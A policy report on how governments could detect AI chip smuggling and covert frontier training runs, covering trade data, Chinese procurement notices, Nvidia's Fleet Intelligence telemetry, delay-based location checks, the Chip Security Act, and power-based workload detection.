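importer's figure ≈ exporter's figure × (1 + freight and insurance).

If Taiwan reports sending $500 million of servers to Malaysia, and freight and insurance add 2%, Malaysia should record about $510 million. If it records only $400 million, servers worth $110 million, with perhaps 3,000 chips, have gone somewhere else or entered under another code or value. The analyst has to wait for the slower of the two countries to publish its data, and probably for another month after that, because goods that leave on 30 April arrive in May.

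Mirror gaps, the differences between two countries' records of the same trade, can be large for legitimate reasons. For 2017 the United States reported a goods deficit with China of about $375 billion, while China reported a surplus of about $276 billion, a gap of $99 billion. Much of the gap came from goods that passed through Hong Kong and other ports, where traders added their own margins and the final destination could change, so it would have been a serious mistake to treat the whole amount as smuggling.

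Customs records can also be checked against the capacity of the data centres meant to house the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg found a gap between the capacity of Megaspeed's declared data centres and the hardware it had imported. At one kilowatt each, 136,000 chips would need 136 megawatts, and satellite images of cooling equipment could help show whether the declared sites could support that load. But a shortfall wouldn't prove that the chips had gone to China, because they could be in storage. American officials reportedly found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site tied to Megaspeed, according to Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025).

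### What Chinese tenders reveal

Public bodies in China often have to announce a purchase before they make it, and their notices can name the exact chip. China's Ministry of Finance told them in *财政部关于开展政府采购意向公开工作的通知* (2020) to publish their plans at least 30 days before a procurement begins. An earlier notice, *财政部关于做好政府采购信息公开工作的通知* (2015), requires them to publish the winner within two working days, and the contract within two working days of signing it. They can't treat the product's model, unit price or total value as a trade secret.

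In principle, procurement notices reveal purchases much faster than trade statistics. An observer who checked every day could learn of a purchase a month before the tender opened, and see a signed contract within days. But buyers can skip the 30-day wait if they have an urgent need they couldn't foresee, and the 2015 notice lets them withhold state secrets. A government preparing a dash could use both exemptions. The rules also cover only bodies that spend public budgets, while private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance buy much of China's AI hardware.

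The purchases researchers have found are small. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. One state-owned institute bought four A100s, which the United States had barred from China since 2022, for a "communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

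Military procurement notices show similar quantities. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a People's Liberation Army (PLA) laboratory that requested 16 H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared signals. In July 2024, another unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose owner could supply Nvidia chips, which would have given the unit more computing power without any chips being delivered. McFaul and Bresnick say that such documents can't show how much the PLA uses American chips.

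A tender shows what a buyer wants, which may be more than it gets. The Wire China reports that PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that the records don't show whether controlled chips reached those buyers. WireScreen, the data company that collected the records, mentions failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. Other notices conceal real purchases. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, found American chips disguised inside servers listed as domestic in the paperwork, and C4ADS found chips buried in large orders for many products.

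Researchers have also been slow to publish what the notices contain. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analyses PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 but is dated February 2026, at least 13 months after the last request. For an investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents, which would take one person about 240 working days at a minute each. A government could use software to search new notices for chip names every day, though a simple search would miss disguised purchases.

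Chinese official sites are becoming harder to open from abroad. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half didn't open from abroad. About 10% of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors, and poor network connections explained most of the other failures. The test covered government sites in general, so the share of procurement notices that foreigners can't open may be larger or smaller.

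In 2022 and 2023 foreigners also lost access to several private databases, including Qichacha, which analysts use to find out who owns a supplier. According to MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, the government requires data providers to restrict foreign users. An intelligence agency could get around a location block by connecting through a computer in China. Deletion is harder to overcome, because an observer would need to have saved the original pages beforehand. After a United Nations report on Xinjiang drew on Chinese government websites, Brussee writes, officials took down several of the sources and later put them back without the sensitive parts.

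### From first shipment to public charge

Criminal cases give the firmest evidence of diversion, but they usually become public long after the chips have moved. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said that he and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The announcement came about 14 months after the first shipments. Investigators knew earlier, since he had entered his plea in October 2025 and the court had kept it sealed.

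In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men over deals made in 2023 and 2024, so the delay was between two months and just over two years. They accused the men of misleading the server makers Dell and Super Micro about who would use the machines. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore's authorities said they might have contained chips that Nvidia couldn't legally sell to China, the Taipei Times reports. The charges are for fraud and don't establish where the servers ended up.

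Megaspeed is a much bigger case. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that a Chinese gaming company set it up in 2023 and that by mid-2024 Megaspeed had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, four to 17 months after opening the investigation. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. By late November 2026, officials had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

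These dates come from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026, as summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The suspicions had been public for more than a year, since a New York Times investigation and a senator's letter of 13 October 2025, but official confirmation came two to three years after the government's investigation began. Measuring latency by the official announcement would therefore greatly overestimate how long the government took to notice.

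The departments rarely comment on open cases, but they did so here because news organisations had reported a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who left Megaspeed in August 2025. American officials suspect that she had links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the accusation and Reuters couldn't verify it independently, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos oficializa la investigación contra Megaspeed* (2026). The attorney general said investigators had not determined whether she was a spy, MeriTalk reports.

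Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned before the end of the month. He has said there is no evidence of chip diversion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia promised on 30 November to check customers' sites after delivery and to require location-checking software at some foreign cloud companies.

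Even a complete record of Megaspeed's imports would not have shown who was using the chips. The company rents chips to Alibaba, and when Bloomberg made its count, American rules allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China. A customer in Hangzhou may be using a server that customs records place in Malaysia.

### Counting China's chips

Rented chips are the largest part of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates for China. The estimate is the sum of four sources, each with a 90% range.

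| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulations built on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Chinese companies' reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known data centres, tenders and a guess at the rest |

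Only the legal imports, 16% of the total, should appear under their real description in China's trade figures. Chinese-made chips cross no border, so customs records omit the roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Huawei's two main models. Analysts estimate these from company reports and stock-market prospectuses, whose information may be many months old when published.

A single late discovery can substantially change an estimate of chip smuggling. ChinaTalk first estimated that smugglers had brought 240,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. It raised the figure to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The increase reflected new information about 2025, not new shipments. The additional 72,000 H100-equivalents are nearly as much computing capacity as Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's whole Horinger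 campus.

A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing needed to train and run China's AI models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the uncertainties are large enough that some of it may be luck. A reader's comment provides another check by citing a Chinese official's claim that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if 8-bit, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

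ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the whole estimate. A developer that secretly bought 200,000 H100s could cut the illustrative 145-day training run to 48 days. The purchase would add only 7% to the central figure, which is too little for anyone to detect by watching the national total.

### When a late record still comes first

Imported chips can't be used until they are installed, so even slow records may be published before the chips start work. Epoch AI allows three months for this delay, so a chip that ships on the day of sale would start work 91 days later. Taiwan would publish its monthly trade figures 50 to 79 days before that date, and the United States would publish its figures 27 to 56 days before. Nvidia's accounts could appear anywhere from 60 days before to 30 days after.

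Three months is typical, but a hurried developer could move faster. If a hall with spare power and cooling is ready and the servers are running three weeks after they ship, Taiwan's figures would appear between nine days before the servers start running and 20 days after. A licence application or purchase notice would still come first, if the observer had access to it.

A developer that stockpiles chips for a year before using them gives customs analysts plenty of time to find and count them. But taking the chips out of storage creates no trade record, so the analysts wouldn't know when the developer started using them.

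## Location checks and status reports sent by the chips

Taking AI chips out of storage leaves no customs record, but software on their servers could report that the chips are in use within minutes of the servers starting up. Such reports could also show that a chip had stopped responding or was no longer where its buyer had promised to keep it. This is cooperative monitoring, because the owner has to install the software or the maker has to build the function into the chip. A signal can arrive in seconds, but finding out why one is missing may take days or weeks.

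### Measuring distance with a signed reply

A chip's owner can easily give a false address, and GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. Delay-based location checks rely on the speed of light instead, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The check starts at a landmark, a trusted server at a known place, which sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result. The landmark then checks the signature to confirm which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer. The landmark also measures the round-trip time, t. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

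greatest possible distance = 200 km × t ÷ 2 = 100 km × t,

with t in milliseconds. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark, though it may be much closer.

Network delays make the chip look farther away than it is. Suppose a chip is 300 km from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, but the cable between them takes a 450 km route. Light takes 4.5 milliseconds to make the round trip. If network equipment and signing the reply add 1.5 milliseconds, the total is 6 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 600 km away, twice the true distance. That still rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre. A cautious inspector would also allow for radio or laser links through the air, where signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 900 km.

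A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because the chip may have moved or the network may just be busy. The landmark can send a hundred challenges in a few minutes and use the fastest reply, which removes most of the random delay but not the delay from the cable's indirect route. Using several landmarks in different directions narrows the area further, since the chip must lie within the distance limit of each.

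Data centres near a border are harder to check. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there could show that a chip is outside China only if the chip's reply came within 1.4 milliseconds. Each extra millisecond of signing time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark, unless the inspector knows the minimum signing time and can safely subtract it.

There is little published evidence from tests. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks, but gives no measured distances or error rates. It also cites an IAPS estimate that a full system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the price of the chips.

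### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already collects much of the data a monitoring system would need. It is meant to help data-centre operators find faults and use their chips efficiently. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional service, and it has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

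The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service telemetry that includes each chip's power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and errors. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. On newer chips the agent also handles attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of a chip's identity or state. The chip measures its own firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the result. Nvidia's service compares the result with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

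Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists how often the agent reports.

| Report | Default interval | What the operator can set |
|---|---|---|
| Health data, such as power and utilisation | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Inventory of machines and chips | 1 hour | 5 minutes or longer, or off |
| Attestation | 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer, or off |

Nvidia's *Inventory* page says a newly enrolled machine should appear in one to five minutes. If every server in a hall had the agent, an observer with access to the data could date the hall's start-up to within minutes. At Horinger, Epoch AI's satellite images narrowed the date only to a window of 68 days for one building and 98 days for another.

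These intervals suit a customer who wants the data, but one with something to hide could lengthen them or turn off the reports. The agent can't change a chip's settings or shut it down, and Nvidia says its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

It is also unclear how reliably the service can locate a chip. It shows servers in groups called compute zones, but the operator names the zones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from telemetry and network delay. Nvidia hasn't explained how it will check locations during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid. Attestation proves that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but it doesn't by itself show where the chip is.

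Even an accurate location doesn't identify the chip's user, who may be renting it from another country. Utilisation data show how heavily the chip is used but not by whom, and identifying what it is computing is a separate problem.

### The requirement announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia had reportedly already required enrolment from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, who get better access to its chips.

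The new rule addresses an objection to the original service. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service was unlikely to work as a control on smuggling because operators could decline to take part. But Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) says it isn't yet known when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

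Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. That count isn't limited to Nvidia's chips, but even if only half of them were Nvidia's, the service would cover about 1% of Nvidia's share. Megaspeed alone had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. That same month, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Coverage will presumably grow quickly from this very low level once the requirement takes effect.

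Access to the data could matter even more than coverage. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, and the service sends its alerts to the customer. If BIS sees the records only when it audits a company, the time between audits determines the delay, however often the chips report. With annual audits, BIS would see a change made at a random time six months later on average. Quarterly audits would reduce the average delay to about six weeks, which is still as long as the dash itself.

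### From a missed report to an alert

An inspectorate that received every report directly would need a rule for missing reports, because chips fail, networks go down and operators shut machines down for maintenance. Fleet Intelligence retries a failed transmission up to three times by default, which handles brief faults but not a broken server.

As an illustration, take 100,000 chips that each report once a day and miss 2% of their reports for innocent reasons. The inspectorate raises an alarm when a chip misses k reports in a row. If the misses are independent, the number of false alarms a day is

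100,000 × 0.98 × 0.02ᵏ.

The factor 0.98 is the chance that the chip reported normally just before the run of misses, and including it ensures that each run is counted only once. If somebody disconnects a chip at a random moment between two reports, the alarm comes k − 0.5 days later on average.

| Misses before an alarm | False alarms per day | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,960 | 0.5 days |
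| 2 | 39 | 1.5 days |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.5 days |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.5 days |

A real fault can make a chip miss several daily reports in a row, so waiting for three misses doesn't rule out false alarms. If every chip spends one week a year out of service for repair, about 270 of the 100,000 start a repair each day, and nearly all of them would set off the alarm. The inspectorate could wait eight days instead of three, or ask operators to register repairs and show the faulty chip. It could also check whether many chips at one site stop reporting at once. If 5,000 did, the loss would stand out on the first day, but an owner who removed 20 a day could hide them among the repairs.

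The alarm then has to become a credible alert. Suppose the inspectorate gives the operator two days to explain and needs another seven to get somebody to the site. With three daily misses, the total is

2.5 + 2 + 7 = 11.5 days.

Hourly reports with the same three-miss rule would cut the first part to two and a half hours and the total to about nine days. Keeping the daily reports but visiting within two days would cut the total to six and a half days. Once reports are daily, visiting sooner therefore saves more time than reporting more often.

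If an owner secretly moved the chips and needed three weeks to ship, install and start them, an alert after eleven and a half days would come more than a week before they were running again. But the visit would show only that the chips were gone, not where they were.

A host government could also seize reporting chips for a dash without moving them. If it cut the connection, tens of thousands of reports would stop at once, which would be a useful warning even before anyone knew why. If it left the connection and software running, the location and attestation reports would look normal, and only the telemetry might change.

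Anyone who physically controls a machine may try to interfere with its reports. Signing the reports makes them harder to fake, but an inspector would still want to visit occasionally to confirm that the reports match the hardware.

### Licences that expire and rules built into the chip

Some researchers propose that chips stop working if their owners stop cooperating. An expiring licence is a signed permit that lets a chip run for a fixed time or number of operations. The owner has to apply for a new one before it runs out, and the issuer can ask for a location check or an inspection first.

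If licences last 30 days, an owner who takes chips to a secret site can run them for at most 30 days before needing a renewal, and for 15 on average if the move comes at a random moment. Licences would raise an alert more slowly than daily reporting, but an owner who never replies eventually loses the use of the chips. Even if the owner renewed every licence just before starting, a six-week dash on those chips would stop 12 days early unless the owner found a way around the licences.

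Licences that count operations could also reveal when chips are being used more heavily. Suppose a chip is normally busy 60% of the time and its licence allows 30 days of work at that rate. At full load, the licence would run out after 18 days. A sudden increase in early renewals would suggest that the owner had put idle chips to work, though it wouldn't show whether the chips were serving new customers or doing research.

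A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would pair each AI chip with a secure processor in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules, such as a cap on the size of a training run. The parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware. In principle, the processor could confirm within seconds that the chip was following the rules, without disclosing the owner's data or models.

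Neither idea would help against a dash in the near future. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches, which suggests that the ones now in use can't enforce an expiring licence. Some forms of licensing might need only new firmware, but a separate secure processor needs new hardware. Transformer reports that major changes to chip design typically take two to three years. Older chips would also stay in service. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, half the stock would have it after one year and three-quarters after two.

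### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that the bill would protect American industry and limit adversaries' access to computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

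The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland cites unnamed sources who say that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

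The Act's deadlines are long compared with any dash by a rival. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the basic requirement. The original version allowed 180 days. If the committee's text became law unchanged in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so those might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman, who has no legal training, worries that even the basic requirement could come too late to matter.

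The committee's text also leaves the method open, so either delay-based checks or periodic audits of the buyer's site would satisfy it. Exporters would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was in a permitted country, but only after "reasonable time" to verify or repair it. This grace period is the legal equivalent of the tolerance for missed reports. A three-day limit would add little to the total latency, while a 30-day limit would use up most of a six-week dash.

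According to Transformer, Nvidia's main objection is that tracking would make foreign customers trust it less and buy fewer of its chips. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after American lawmakers proposed tracking them, and Nvidia replied that the chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. If foreign buyers see American chips as surveillance devices, more of them may choose Huawei's, leaving fewer chips for an American system to monitor. Industry groups told Congress in July 2025 that the requirements were "burdensome" and called for a feasibility review before any law was passed. Nvidia and other companies also argued that tracking was untested and might be technically impossible.

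Supporters reply that a delay-based check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor and doesn't expose the data a chip is processing. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that helps fund Transformer's publisher, says Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS researchers estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the whole system could be running in as little as six months.

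The claim that tracking is infeasible has become harder to defend. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that tracking was technically doable. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced its own requirement for foreign neoclouds. That makes basic reporting look practical, but it doesn't show how accurate the location checks are or how well they resist tampering. The commercial objection also remains, since foreign buyers may distrust even harmless tracking.

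### Chips that send nothing

The Act and Nvidia's requirement deal with American chips abroad. Neither would make American developers report on chips at home, so a Chinese analyst watching for an American dash would learn nothing from them. The committee's text applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It might therefore not cover a chip already installed abroad until that chip was re-exported or transferred.

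Coverage of older chips is also limited. Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation works only on the newer two. The H100 demonstration suggests that Hopper's hardware can sign location challenges, so Nvidia might be able to close part of this gap with software. The service doesn't support the A100, an older chip that still appears in Chinese tenders.

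The system doesn't cover China's own chips, and the owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to install the agent. Together, these chips make up nearly half of ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's computing capacity. Nvidia's requirement applies only to chips rented from foreign neoclouds. Chips rented abroad make up about 36% of the estimate, but some of those may belong to American companies or to firms that aren't neoclouds.

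The other 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China. The illustrative 48-day training run needs 300,000 H100s, about a sixth of that amount. If China could connect enough of its chips, it could attempt such a run at home while every rented chip abroad kept reporting normally.

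## Telling how installed chips are being used

If a developer moves 300,000 chips from serving customers to training a model, the inventory, location checks and satellite images stay the same. An observer who fears a dash therefore has to find out what the chips are computing. In experiments published in 2026, researchers detected training within seconds or minutes, but their methods need equipment at the site or data from the chips. The experiments mostly covered conventional training, while a dash might depend more on reinforcement learning or on AI systems doing research.

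Instruments can tell training from inference because the chips go through different steps. In inference, a model reads a prompt and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, in which the model processes the text. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. Research has no distinct pattern, because it combines small training runs, tests of finished models and ordinary programs.

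| Method | Access needed | Soonest answer once in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm in a site's power draw | A fast meter on the supply line | 5–10 minutes |
| Current drawn by one chip | A probe on the chip's power cables | Seconds |
| Utilisation and other telemetry | Readings from the chip that the owner can't alter | 5–30 seconds |
| Traffic between machines | Taps on the site's internal network | Minutes, in principle |
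| Signed logs | Special firmware and inspections | Days to weeks |
| Re-running declared work | The owner's code and data, and a trusted data centre | Days |

### The rhythm of synchronised training

When thousands of chips train one model, they work in sync. About once a second, they compute and then exchange results, drawing roughly 30% less power during the exchange. Chips that serve customers handle requests at irregular times, so their power draw fluctuates without a regular cycle.

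The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for that beat in five minutes of readings from a meter on the whole site. It divides the readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then searches for the best path from frame to frame and scores it:

score = (total contrast along the path − penalty for its jumps) ÷ number of frames.

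The detector has to track a changing frequency because the rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or the network gets congested. In simulations, a simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift. The tracking detector caught at least 96% even with the largest drift, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A utility's hourly figure would not show the rhythm because it averages over thousands of cycles.

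A 1% rate still means about three false alarms a day at each site, since a day contains 288 five-minute windows. The paper reduces this by combining windows. For each window it calculates p, roughly the share of training-free windows that look at least as much like training, and converts it into

e = 1 ÷ (2√p).

The method multiplies the values of e from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. With 5,000 windows without training for comparison, e can't exceed about 35.4. Two windows at that maximum give a product of about 1,250, so the earliest possible alarm comes after two windows, or ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without the main training run, the method raised three false alarms.

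These results all come from simulated power data. The model of training power rests on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real site. An alarm would show only that the load has a regular cycle, which could also come from inference in large, regular batches or from a chip's own power controls. Batteries that smooth a site's load for the grid could flatten the cycle, unless the meter sits between the batteries and the chips.

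### Measuring one chip

A probe on a single chip can record far more detail than a meter on the whole site. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other types of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, when the chip mostly waits for its memory. Keeping only one reading in 256 barely reduced the accuracy, so equipment that samples much more slowly might be good enough.

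That classifier had to learn from examples of training. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead learned what the owner's declared work looks like and flagged anything else. On one H200, Kimpson inserted 192 bouts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into periods of declared inference, then excluded four that the recording cut short. The monitor caught the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

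The monitor depends heavily on good reference recordings. When the recordings left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, a fault that inspectors would soon notice. A subtler fault arose when idle periods were left out of the recordings from which the monitor learned its patterns but included in those used to set its alarm threshold. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 bouts and raised no alarms on the declared work. Inspectors could find this fault by running some known training as a test. In such a test, the working monitor flagged all of the training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

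Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and utilisation, rather than an external probe. They recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier recognised training with 98.2% accuracy from 30 seconds of data and did almost as well with five seconds. Fleet Intelligence collects similar data, but its default of one report a minute is too slow for this method.

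An owner can lower these detection rates by falsifying the readings or disguising the training, to below half in the hardest tests. But disguising the training usually makes it slower or less efficient.

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms across a whole site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time, so among 100,000 chips serving customers it might flag 3,000 at any moment. If the rate implied by Kimpson's single false alarm is typical, the same chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could disregard alarms unless thousands of chips trigger them together and stay in alarm for an hour, as chips in a large training run should. But a new program for serving customers might also trigger alarms on every chip at once.

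### Traffic between machines

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outside observers can't see the exchanges between training chips, because these take place on a data centre's internal network. For someone inside, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests looking at the number of chips taking part, steady use near their peak speed, and the patterns in which they communicate. The chips or the network switches could record these signs.

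Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go further by proposing taps that copy the data passing between chips. Analysts could then check whether the traffic matches the work the owner has declared. The copied data could reveal much more than whether a chip is training, but it would include valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the place where it is analyzed. Some taps could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around them.

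The experimental support is indirect. Rahman and Tajdari found that training across several chips was easier to recognise than training on one, partly because of the traffic between chips. But their largest machines had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the distinction

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the update resembles conventional training.

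By Rahman and Tajdari's ratio, training on a token takes three times as much computation as producing it. But chips work less efficiently when they produce tokens one at a time. If, for illustration, they achieved only a tenth of their training speed, every three chip-hours of training would need ten of inference, so inference would take up 77% of the total. If the developer divided 300,000 chips in that proportion, about 231,000 would only produce attempts and never update a weight. A probe on one of those chips would correctly identify inference. Even a perfect classifier covering the whole site would find only about 69,000 chips training, less than a quarter of those involved in the training effort.

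The rhythm in a site's power may also be harder to find during reinforcement learning. Attempts vary in length, and a full cycle could take minutes, far longer than the roughly one-second cycles the detector looks for. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their 446 ordinary training runs, though they do list supervised training, training spread over several chips, and fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart also focus on large initial training runs, but accept that future agreements may need to cover inference and later training.

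A fleet of AI researchers would blur the distinction even more, because most of its work is inference. An observer would have to know what the chips were producing and for whom. Unlike answers to customers, a research fleet's output can stay on site, but so can the output of AI that a company uses for ordinary internal work.

### Checking declared work

Another approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is to have the owner account for all of its chips' time. The owner keeps a register of the work each chip has done, and inspectors check the entries. The owner then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. In one week, 300,000 chips provide 50.4 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, the other 2.5 million equal 15,000 chips working full time.

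Inspectors can check entries by re-running a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. This works for inference as well as training, so it avoids part of the difficulty with reinforcement learning. Re-running 1% of one day's work from 300,000 chips takes 3,000 chip-days, or three days on 1,000 trusted chips. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". A successful re-run shows only that the chips could have done the declared work, not that they did nothing else.

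Inspectors might hope to find the rest from the electricity bill, since every operation uses energy:

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead.

But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. They found that, in the worst case, power readings alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure exceeds 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

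When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the observed operating conditions, and the owner accepted further restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. At a site with 300,000 chips, that equals the work of 17,700 chips. The illustrative training run that takes 300,000 chips 48 days would take 17,700 chips more than two years. Checks this strict could therefore rule out a hidden run of that size within a dash, but not a programme of smaller experiments.

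### Sampling chips for traces of training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check a large stock of chips by examining only a few of them. Under this scheme, each chip's firmware copies the model weights in its memory at random moments and records a hash, a short code that identifies that exact copy. The owner keeps the copy and a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors then choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner must supply a matching transcript, and the inspectors test whether that training would have produced those weights.

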